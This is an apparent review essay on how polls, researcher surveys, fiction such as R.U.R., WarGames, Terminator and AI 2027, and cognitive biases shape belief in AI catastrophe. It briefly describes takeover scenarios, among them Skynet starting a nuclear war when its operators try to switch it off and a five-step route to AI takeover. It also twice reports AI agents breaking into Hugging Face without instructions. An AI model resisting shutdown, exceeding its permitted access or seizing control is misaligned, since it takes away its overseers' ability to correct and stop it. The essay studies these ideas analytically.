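*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against the idea that fear of a future catastrophe distracts individuals from present concerns, but says they leave open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

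*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) critiques, premise by premise, the argument that fear of a future catastrophe crowds out present concerns. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Critics also say that the talk lets executives dominate policy debates. Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy executives have long dominated such debates, usually by playing down the dangers.

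The evidence on legislation is more direct. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed the one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement of May 2023, dealt with bias, fraud and job losses among other things. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported, though they grant that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a takeover. (One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, but anyone can check the bills.)

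Funding for work on present concerns doesn't seem to have disappeared either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a three-year grant of $1.33 million, compared with a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November were about subjects related to catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, since climate summits don't spend much time on local air pollution. A House of Lords committee, however, warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

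Polls from 2026 also suggest that fear of a future catastrophe has not crowded out present concerns. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 70 percent of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about two-thirds of Democrats told the Associated Press in September that they were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. That month, when warnings about extinction were most prominent, 53 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March (55 percent).

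All this evidence shows that concern, grants and laws about present harms held steady or grew while people talked more about extinction. They might have grown faster without that talk, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Distraction may be most plausible in newspapers, where space is plainly limited, but that is also where there is the least evidence.

### What researchers name first

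Americans rate present dangers above extinction when they judge each separately. In the ABC poll of October 2026, about twice as many people saw a high risk of hacking (73 percent) or job losses (65 percent) as saw a high risk of extinction. AI researchers seem to have the same priorities, although the evidence comes from a very different question.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that their team at University College London ran in June and July 2024. The 4,260 respondents had written papers on AI or related subjects and worked in more than 90 countries. The team asked them to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, then assigned each of 3,718 answers to up to three categories.

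| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4 percent became the headline. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), written by a member of the team, has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because a question that allows only one worry measures salience, meaning what comes to mind first, and not how probable people think the other worries are. If you asked homeowners what one thing most worried them about their house, many would probably mention the roof or the damp and few would mention fire, even though most of them have fire insurance.

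The two best-known figures about AI researchers are easy to confuse because they measure different things. The 5 percent in Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* is the probability given by the typical researcher in AI Impacts' survey. The 3 percent from University College London is a share of researchers. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance could, without contradiction, name misinformation as her main worry.

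The figure also depends on how the team drew the categories. Someone who wrote that people might lose control of AI could be counted under "alignment and control" instead of "existential risk". Together with advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent), those two categories total up to 12 percent, which would be larger than any single category in the table. Some of those people won't have had a catastrophe in mind, so 12 percent is too high a measure of existential worry, though 3.4 percent may be too low.

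O'Donovan and colleagues also take the answers as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their results are more mixed, since 51 percent of the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24 percent disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent compared with 1 percent) and less likely to name hype (2 percent compared with 10 percent).

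The team emailed 99,516 researchers who had written AI papers. It reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis uses answers from only about 4 percent of those invited. The answers date from the summer of 2024, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Still, the broad result agrees with what people say when they choose from a list. Researchers and the British public both picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms. The two groups differ much more about whether AI is worth it, with 9 percent of researchers and 28 percent of the public saying the risks outweigh the benefits.

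### Likely, but not a priority

Voters also have to choose when a pollster asks for their top issues, and few of those who think AI is likely to cause human extinction choose AI. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain reports that 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6 percent put AI among their two top issues. Twenty-five percent said extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

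If 27 percent of voters expected extinction and 25 percent expected it but didn't prioritise AI, only about 2 percent both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7 percent of the people who expected extinction, compared with about 5 or 6 percent of everybody else. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but they suggest that voters who thought extinction likely were hardly any more inclined to prioritise AI. Most of those who did prioritise it were presumably thinking of something else, such as jobs.

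One explanation is that people answer such questions casually. A voter may use "likely" loosely, as some of Yahoo's respondents seem to have done, or say it to show that she dislikes AI, and forget about it by the next question. The 7 percent fits this explanation well, since a firmly held belief ought to affect people's priorities more. Pollsters could check by asking the same people again a month later, because casual answers should change more than firm ones.

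People may also feel helpless. *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (CBS News, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Americans expect government policy to fail to ensure appropriate use, and Quinnipiac found in September that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Somebody who thinks nothing will be done has less reason to make AI a voting issue. But Americans also expect little of government on many issues they still rank highly, so helplessness can hardly be the main reason AI ranks low.

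Or voters may not see either party as better on AI. The Pulse of NH reports that in the October poll, 26 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 19 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 49 percent trusted neither. But Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that in April, 51 percent of voters said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent said the Republicans would, which leaves almost nobody undecided. It seems that most voters will pick a party if they have to, but about half would rather pick neither. An issue gives people little reason to vote for either party if neither looks better on it. This may be changing, since Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in September and President Trump rejected the idea.

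Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs favour an explanation based on distance, in which the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed bans on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion across the United States, would be unpopular, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it had happened. Distance in time would also fit Rethink Priorities' finding that far fewer Americans expected extinction within ten years than within fifty.

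Yet distance can't fully explain AI's low priority, because many people also expect AI to destroy jobs, a much nearer and more familiar harm, and still only 6 percent put AI in their top two. It may be hard for any issue to score high on the priority question. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, asked about 39 issues, and if voters could pick just two from a list that long, each issue would get about 5 percent on average. AI ranked 29th of the 39 but had risen in importance more than any other issue in a year. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* adds that it had passed guns, climate change and abortion. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 voters in June to name the most important political issue in their own words, 32 percent said the economy and 1 percent said climate. AI wasn't among the answers listed.

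Each explanation probably accounts for some of the gap. The published results don't show how much each contributes, because that would require asking the same voters when they expect the danger, whether they think anyone can stop it, and which party they trust to handle it.

### Support for a pause and for safety standards

People who leave AI off their list of priorities may still want the government to act on it. In Politico's September poll, 48 percent of Americans wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI, 31 percent wanted to continue and 22 percent didn't know. A pause had the support of 58 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 44 percent of Donald Trump's, according to The Blaze. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the same pollster's results from six countries, explains the choice that people faced. They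 could say that AI is good enough now and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue for the sake of significant benefits. Support for a pause ran from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain. (The article speaks of majorities, but by its own figures Britain was the only country where more than half chose a pause.)

With only two options, people who wanted something in between had to pick a side or say they didn't know. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most Americans think the country must develop it faster than China. So a slowdown is popular, few people want a permanent halt, and support for a temporary pause depends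 on which other options a poll includes.

Safety standards are more popular than either. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent opposed this. Since 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, at least 13 percent of adults backed the standards without sharing that concern. They may have been thinking of fraud or hacking, or may believe that companies should have to test what they sell.

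The difference in what the polls asked helps explain the gap between Quinnipiac's 86 percent and The Argument's 6 percent. Quinnipiac's respondents had to give up only some speed in AI development, which most of them didn't much want anyway, whereas The Argument's voters could name only two issues. To find out how much people care about safety standards, a pollster would have to pair the standards with a drawback people would notice, such as higher taxes or a candidate they otherwise dislike.

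Americans who have done more than answer polls about AI have mostly acted on local concerns. Birnbaum describes data centres as one of the most potent AI issues in the 2026 midterm elections, after protests in communities across the country. Sixty-five percent of Americans opposed having one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Those protests could slow AI down as effectively as protests about extinction would, since companies need data centres to train larger models.

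## What does fiction do to the sense of how likely and how near the danger is?

An AI catastrophe has so far happened only in stories, and people who try to imagine one mostly borrow from them. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied a technical subject, about the long-term future of AI and robots. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

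People can know a story without believing it. A story can make a danger easier to picture, make it seem more likely, or make it seem closer, and it can do any one of these without the others. Its effect depends a lot on how far from the audience's own time the writer sets the disaster.

### Five distances

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1921, begins in a factory that makes artificial workers. The manager promises that within ten years nobody will have to work. The next act takes place ten years later, when people have stopped having children, governments have used robots as soldiers, and a revolt is about to begin. The audience sees how the dependence starts and what it leads to, but not the decade in between, when people could still have changed course. As the robots surround the factory, one of its directors says that the managers never decided how many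 to make, because the whole world wanted them. This resembles the gradual route to catastrophe, in which people hand over one thing after another for reasons that seem sensible. But Čapek ends the play with a sudden massacre, and a gradual catastrophe could happen without one.

The film *WarGames* (1983) is set in its own time and relies on hardly any new technology. American commanders put a computer in charge of the nuclear missiles after too many officers fail to turn their launch keys in a drill. A teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game, which the computer, without malice, tries to finish with real missiles.

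Because the story was set in the present, people who knew the systems could check whether it was possible. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that President Reagan saw the film that June and asked his most senior general whether it could really happen. A week later the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. But the general's answer was about outsiders breaking into government computers, not about a computer starting a war.

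In *Terminator 2* (1991), a military AI called Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, becomes self-aware on 29 August and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. Three billion people die, about half of humanity at the time. The war was six years away for the film's first audiences, and later films moved it to 2004 and then to 2017. None of these dates was a forecast, since nobody had worked them out from trends in computing.

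Randall Munroe's webcomic puts the danger earlier than the films do. xkcd's *Robot Future* (2018) is a timeline that runs from "now" to when AI can control unstoppable swarms of killer robots, and then to when AI becomes self-aware and rebels. Munroe labels the stretch after the rebellion as the part lots of people seem to worry about, but he worries about the stretch before it, when the robots still do what their owners want. An earlier comic similarly contrasts the Terminator with the armed drones that already patrol the skies, according to explain xkcd's *More Accurate*, a fan's guide to it. The hidden caption of xkcd's *Robots*, also earlier, advises readers to be nervous about "the people with the resources to build them".

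Munroe's timeline is a useful correction for anyone who thinks there is no danger until a machine becomes self-aware. But it also ties rebellion to self-awareness, and that link now looks doubtful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without instructions, and people could see that they had done so without deciding whether they were self-aware.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, places the danger nearest. It describes the near future period by period from mid-2025, following a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose systems learn to write code, then learn to do AI research, and then become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Readers can choose between two endings, and in the darker one AI replaces humanity. Nearly a million people visited the website within weeks.

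### What a plot needs

Writers build tension with a few standard devices, and each of them changes the danger as well as the mood.

A countdown is the most obvious way fiction makes danger feel near. In *WarGames* the computer works out the launch code one character at a time while the generals watch, and the *AI 2027* website has a panel of statistics that changes as the reader scrolls. A countdown keeps attention on the last chance to prevent a disaster, which polls about AI mostly don't cover. But it leaves out doubt about the date, which is most of what forecasters argue about. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought AGI, if it comes this century, was as likely to arrive between 2039 and 2065 as outside those years.

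Fiction also features the expert nobody believes. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor knows the date of the war, but her doctors keep her locked in a psychiatric hospital. This is realistic enough, since institutions do sometimes ignore good warnings, but the audience has already seen a robot from the future and knows she is right. The film also has no equally qualified character who disagrees with her. Outside films, people who ignore one expert are often listening to another. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, for example, shared a prize for work on the same technology, and they disagree about whether it could kill everyone.

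Stories also compress years into days or hours. Skynet goes from its first day of service to nuclear war in 25 days, and in the climate film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) an ice age arrives within days. This compression gives a fair idea of how helpless institutions would be if AI improved itself very fast. But it leaves out the failed trials, lawsuits and repairs that slow most technologies down, which are the basis of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for expecting slow change. Viewers can't learn from such a film whether there would be time to react, because the writer decided in advance that there wouldn't be.

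The last device is a single visible villain, which gives the audience someone to fear and fight. It also leaves out the customers, managers and governments whose choices led to the machine, so the danger seems to end when the hero destroys the villain. *WarGames* works as a thriller without a villain. *AI 2027* has one, a system called Agent-4, but it also follows the executives and officials who decide whether to keep using it, which makes it more realistic in this respect than most films.

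### *AI 2027* and its dates

*AI 2027* also differs from the films in that its writers meant it to resemble a forecast and have since checked it. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the writers, says that a vague statement about the future is more likely to be true, but that working through a detailed one can be useful even if it is improbable. The dates in the story were close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team started writing.

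By the time *AI 2027* was published, nobody on its team had a median forecast as early as 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the blogger who wrote much of the story's text, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the story kept 2027 in its title, and many readers took that as a prediction. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critic argued that language models would stall before then, and a member of the team replied that they all expected a later date than 2027 too. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct what it called common misunderstandings about its dates.

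A month later Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's first year with what had happened. Some of the results follow.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% |
| Leading company has revenue of $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
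| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Lead of perhaps 0–2 months |
| AI "personal assistants" struggle to attract users | They did |
| A new AI is "great at helping with AI research" | Helpful with coding, less so with the rest |

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule and that progress on the measurable ones was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In the story, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would begin after about 32 months and last from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

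The 65 percent is a rough figure, because it depends on the method of averaging and because Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work. They averaged by category so that predictions about computing power, which made up seven of the fifteen, wouldn't dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. Still, hardly any other story about AI contains enough numbers to grade. Astral Codex Ten's friendly review of the scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 finds that he got most of the following years right. His misses include AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy three years before he expected, and a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come.

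Kokotajlo's own expectations have since moved both later and earlier. In February 2026 his median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In September Kokotajlo told the Senate that AI research had an even chance of being fully automated by the end of 2028.

The original date also rested partly on a peculiar piece of mathematics. The team measured progress by the length of task that AI could complete, and gave about 40 percent of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 4, the third about 3.6 and so on, and infinitely many doublings take

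4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On the team's curve, AI would be able to do tasks of any length in under four years, whether it started with tasks of fifteen minutes or fifteen nanoseconds. The team used the curve only up to a threshold and has since revised the model. But a reader of the story would not have guessed that the date depended so heavily on how quickly the team assumed the doubling time would shrink.

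Gary Marcus, who objects to the whole genre, argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that AI 2027 is a thriller made to look like science, in which each new system is more impressive than the last and nobody explains how anyone built it. He shares the team's wish to alert people to the danger, but thinks the story works against that aim because investors hear that superintelligence is imminent and give AI companies more money, while hawks in Washington and Beijing hear that they are in a race. He doesn't measure either effect. Lifland and Kokotajlo's results support his 2025 point that a delay in any early step would push back everything after it.

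### Why a story can feel likelier than a claim

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term **availability** for judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Imagined examples seem to count too. Before the 1976 American election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and afterwards they thought that candidate had the better chance.

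Imagining can also have the opposite effect. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to picture catching it. When the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, the students thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, the effort of imagining them made the disease seem less likely. Films may do something similar for AI. A metal skeleton with red eyes is easy to picture, but a slow loss of human influence is more like the inflamed liver, and people who try to imagine it and fail may conclude that it won't happen. (Pachur's results suggest, though, that examples from people's own lives count for more than examples in the media.)

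Fiction can also influence beliefs by absorbing the reader. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this "transportation", meaning that a reader's feelings, attention and mental images are all caught up in the story. They gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. Their scale for measuring absorption has eleven general items, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and four about particular images (OnFiction, 2014). In the first experiment, with 97 people, more absorbed readers held more beliefs that fitted the story. In the second, with 69, absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the text.

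Those results alone could mean that people who already held such beliefs got more absorbed. But in a later experiment, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that made it harder to get absorbed, and those readers' beliefs changed less. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference, which suggests that knowing the Terminator isn't real may not stop the film from influencing viewers. It is less clear how long the change lasts. In a review, Green and Appel (2024) write that stories change people "at least temporarily".

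The **conjunction fallacy** is the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chance of a disaster in the following year. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the others considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. An earthquake is only one way to get a flood, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. Yet the typical estimate was 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood, and 2.2 percent for a flood from any cause.

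Experienced people made the same error. At a forecasting conference that summer, Tversky and Kahneman put a similar question to 115 people, most of them professional analysts. The typical estimate was 0.47 percent for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, but only 0.14 percent for a break from any cause.

Each student saw only one version of the question, so no one gave contradictory answers. Those who were asked about any flood may not have thought of earthquakes, in which case the detailed version reminded the others of a real danger. A story about AI can be useful in the same way to a reader who has never seen how a catastrophe could happen. It becomes misleading if she then treats the one route she has seen as more probable than all the routes combined.

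Motives seem especially persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and had students rank what the police might find. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it as more likely than drug addiction. That rose to 50 percent when the option said he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, although this version excludes murders for any other reason. Skynet has a similar motive, as it attacks because people are trying to switch it off.

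### Five steps at 70 percent

Suppose a story about AI has five steps. Companies build an AI that can do AI research, it becomes far more capable than people, its aims turn out to differ from theirs, it gains control of something that matters, and nobody manages to stop it. Give each step a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

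or 17 percent. Yet a reader who nods at every step may finish with the feeling that the story is about as likely as its parts. She may even find it more convincing than the bare claim that AI will kill everyone, which gives her nothing to picture.

Marcus makes this argument against *AI 2027* with lower probabilities. He supposes that the dark ending needs eight things to happen, each with a 5 percent chance, and gets about 1 in 26 billion. He calls 5 percent generous, but it is a guess, and the result depends almost entirely on it. At 70 percent for each step, the result would be nearly 6 percent. His figure also applies only to one particular story. An equally detailed story with a happy ending would be just as improbable, and that wouldn't prove that things can't go well.

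This leads to the usual reply, that catastrophe could come by many routes and the total is what matters. If there were four separate stories with a 17 percent chance each, and they were independent, the chance that at least one came true would be 1 − 0.83⁴, or roughly 52 percent. But the stories are unlikely to be independent. If all four need the first two steps above and differ only in the last three, the total falls to

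0.7² × (1 − (1 − 0.7³)⁴) ≈ 0.40

That is still more than twice the figure for one story. Tversky and Kahneman noticed that people tend to underestimate the chance of outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, so someone could overestimate how likely each story she reads is and still underestimate the overall danger. There are also many ways to stop the machine, and each lowers the chance that the last step succeeds.

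Listing the steps to an event can make people underestimate its probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who are asked for a probability at each stage seldom go above 90 percent, and they forget that the later stages are likelier if the early ones have happened. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Giving Trump an even chance at each put his overall chance at about 2 percent, and he won. One win doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong, but a candidate who has survived five hurdles has a better than even chance at the sixth.

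The same caution affects the AI example. Five steps at 90 percent each multiply to 59 percent. Someone who splits the path into ten steps and never goes above 90 percent for any of them can't get a total above 35 percent, however sure she is. A partial check is to estimate the opposite outcome the same way, by listing what has to go right for people to stay safe. The two totals should add up to 100 percent, so if they add up to 40, at least one of the lists is biased.

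Tversky and Kahneman also found a simple way to reduce the conjunction fallacy. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents gave the narrower group the higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25 percent of respondents did so. Readers of a scenario could ask themselves in how many of 100 possible futures the story comes true, and in how many the same ending comes about some other way.

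### What happens to people who watch and read

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, describe in Good Authority how they tested whether films turn people against autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of several popular films and series they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards, and some people's questions used the term "killer robots". Neither the order nor the label made a significant difference overall. Carpenter had found the same for the label in an earlier survey and concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people.

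People who had seen a lot of science fiction did oppose the weapons more, especially if they had answered the film questions first. But Young and Carpenter couldn't choose how much science fiction people had seen, so fans may have had other reasons for their views. The result for the whole sample is firmer, but it doesn't rule out an influence on specialists. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence institute, quotes Paul Scharre, an expert on these weapons, who is struck by how much the Terminator films shape the debate.

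The weapons survey measured approval. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) is a better source on likelihood. It reports a survey that asked 1,078 people in Britain whether they had heard of each of eight common ideas about AI, how they felt about it and how likely it was to come true. People answered the last two questions on ten-point scales, and the table counts the three scores nearest to "concerned" and to "likely".

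| Idea about AI | Had heard of it | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes people over-reliant and replaces them | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| It makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| It strengthens the military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| People prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| It lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
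| It becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| We become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The four best-known ideas are also the four that most people thought likely, as the availability heuristic would predict. But people may also talk more about things that are more likely, and Cave and colleagues point out that several of the less popular ideas were more extreme. Concern follows a different pattern, since an idea that only a fifth of people had heard of worried half of them.

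Cave and colleagues call the third idea "Uprising", but respondents never saw that label. They read only that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, which involves no revolt or deaths. Between 20 and 23 percent of each age group expected this to affect them in their lifetime. The students in Budapest, who mostly described robot wars and machine dictatorships, put such futures 100 to 200 years away. The students were fewer and younger, and lived in another country, but what people pictured probably matters too. People may think a danger is further away the more it resembles a film.

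When 622 of the British respondents explained AI in their own words, a quarter wrote about robots, but only 14 mentioned anything fictional, and two named *The Terminator*.

Researchers have had better chances to study films about other catastrophes. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, on 20 November 1983. Reagan saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed members of the public before and after the broadcast and found that it changed their opinions only modestly. People had already been thinking about nuclear war for nearly forty years, so there was little that one film could add to their views.

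Studies of *The Day After Tomorrow* produced more puzzling results. Anthony Leiserowitz found that 83 percent of Americans who had seen it were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who hadn't, and that viewers rated several climate disasters as more likely than non-viewers did. But people who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film. Thomas Lowe and colleagues instead questioned British viewers before and after they watched it. Their concern rose, but afterwards they thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely, and they had trouble telling which parts of the film were science. The film's ice age arrives in a week, which may have made slower climate change seem far-fetched too.

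*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a program that helps people write a personal story about what a distant policy risk could mean for them. The stories made the risks feel closer but changed opinions less reliably. One possible reason is that people had more settled views on one of the topics, science funding, than on the other, satellites, which had received about a thirtieth of the news coverage. Specific details made the stories more vivid but also gave people more to dispute, which is the same trade-off as Lifland's.

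If settled views are harder to shift, people new to the subject of AI catastrophe should change their views most. This happened at a Harvard event where Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a talk about Soares's book, which includes a fictional account of an AI takeover. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the danger and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 percent lowered it. Only 89 people answered both times, they had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group, so the talk's effect on a more ordinary audience could be much smaller. The event also consisted of argument and questions rather than a story. In Field's reading experiment, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner changed the AI experts' views no more than the other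 passages did.

Fiction may have more effect on what people think is right than on what they expect. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The stories didn't lower people's trust in politics, although critics of the genre had assumed they would.

### Too believable, or too silly?

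Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people reason from "fictional evidence". A screenwriter picks events because they make a good film, so a film about a robot war, or about loyal robots, is no evidence of how likely either is. Few people claim that it is, but Yudkowsky objected that discussions of AI so often begin with *The Terminator*. Even someone who answers that it won't be like that has accepted one scenario out of a vast number as the subject of the argument.

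The Budapest interviews fit this description well. One student said that she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection didn't expect anything like them. Most of the students thought such films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and only two of the 60 considered them highly realistic. Together with Young and Carpenter's results, this makes it doubtful that films have led the public to believe in killer robots. Films seem to have more influence on which dangers people consider than on how likely people think those dangers are.

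The opposite complaint is that fiction makes real dangers sound ridiculous. Vicsek and Pinter think that people may dismiss genuine concerns because they resemble film plots, and a few of their students had become more positive about AI in reaction to all the gloom. This suggestion comes from interviews, and nobody has measured how common such reactions are. Examples are easy to find, though. *My AI Predictions for 2027* lists the "sci-fi Hollywood stuff" in *AI 2027* that it predicts won't happen, including spies stealing an AI company's files. Spies often steal from companies. The prediction may be right in this case, but the fact that such thefts appear in thrillers isn't a reason to think so.

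Some jokes about the danger apply to only one version of it. Munroe, who once built robots at NASA, predicts that any uprising would soon be over because real robots constantly break down and get stuck. That is a decent objection to an army of robots, but it doesn't apply to a program that spreads from one computer to another.

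## How do false alarms, missed dates and real incidents change belief?

Films and scenarios suggest what an AI catastrophe might look like, but none has happened so far. That is a reason to relax, as sceptics say, though a surprisingly weak one.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe and that it carries a 10 percent risk. Three years then pass and nothing happens. The chance of three quiet years was 97 percent if the lower figure is right (0.99³) and 73 percent if the higher one is (0.90³). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, tells her to multiply her starting odds by the ratio of those two chances:

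1 × (0.99³ / 0.90³) ≈ 1.33

Her odds rise from 1:1 to about 1.33:1 in favour of the lower risk, so she is now 57 percent confident of it. Her best estimate of next year's risk falls from 5.5 to 4.9 percent. She would need about 24 quiet years to reach odds of 10:1. If she were choosing between annual risks of 0.1 and 1 percent, three quiet years would give her odds of only 1.03:1.

She learns even less if the danger begins only when superhuman AI exists, because both views predict quiet years until then. People can also only look back on a history in which extinction hasn't happened, and philosophers disagree about whether this weakens the evidence further.

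A missed date is much stronger evidence against a forecaster who was confident. If one person gave a 90 percent chance of catastrophe by the end of the year and another gave 1 percent, a year without one multiplies the odds in favour of the second forecaster by 9.9 (0.99 / 0.10). So it matters whether somebody said that disaster *would* come by a certain date or only that it *could*, and that difference is often lost in headlines.

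### The year-2000 bug

When people work to prevent a disaster and it doesn't happen, it is also hard to tell whether the warning was right. Many twentieth-century programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail, and organisations spent years on repairs. The Commerce Department estimated that this work cost about 100 billion dollars in the United States alone. In January 2000 very little broke. One of the worst failures was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer got pregnant women's ages wrong and more than 150 of them received incorrect results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

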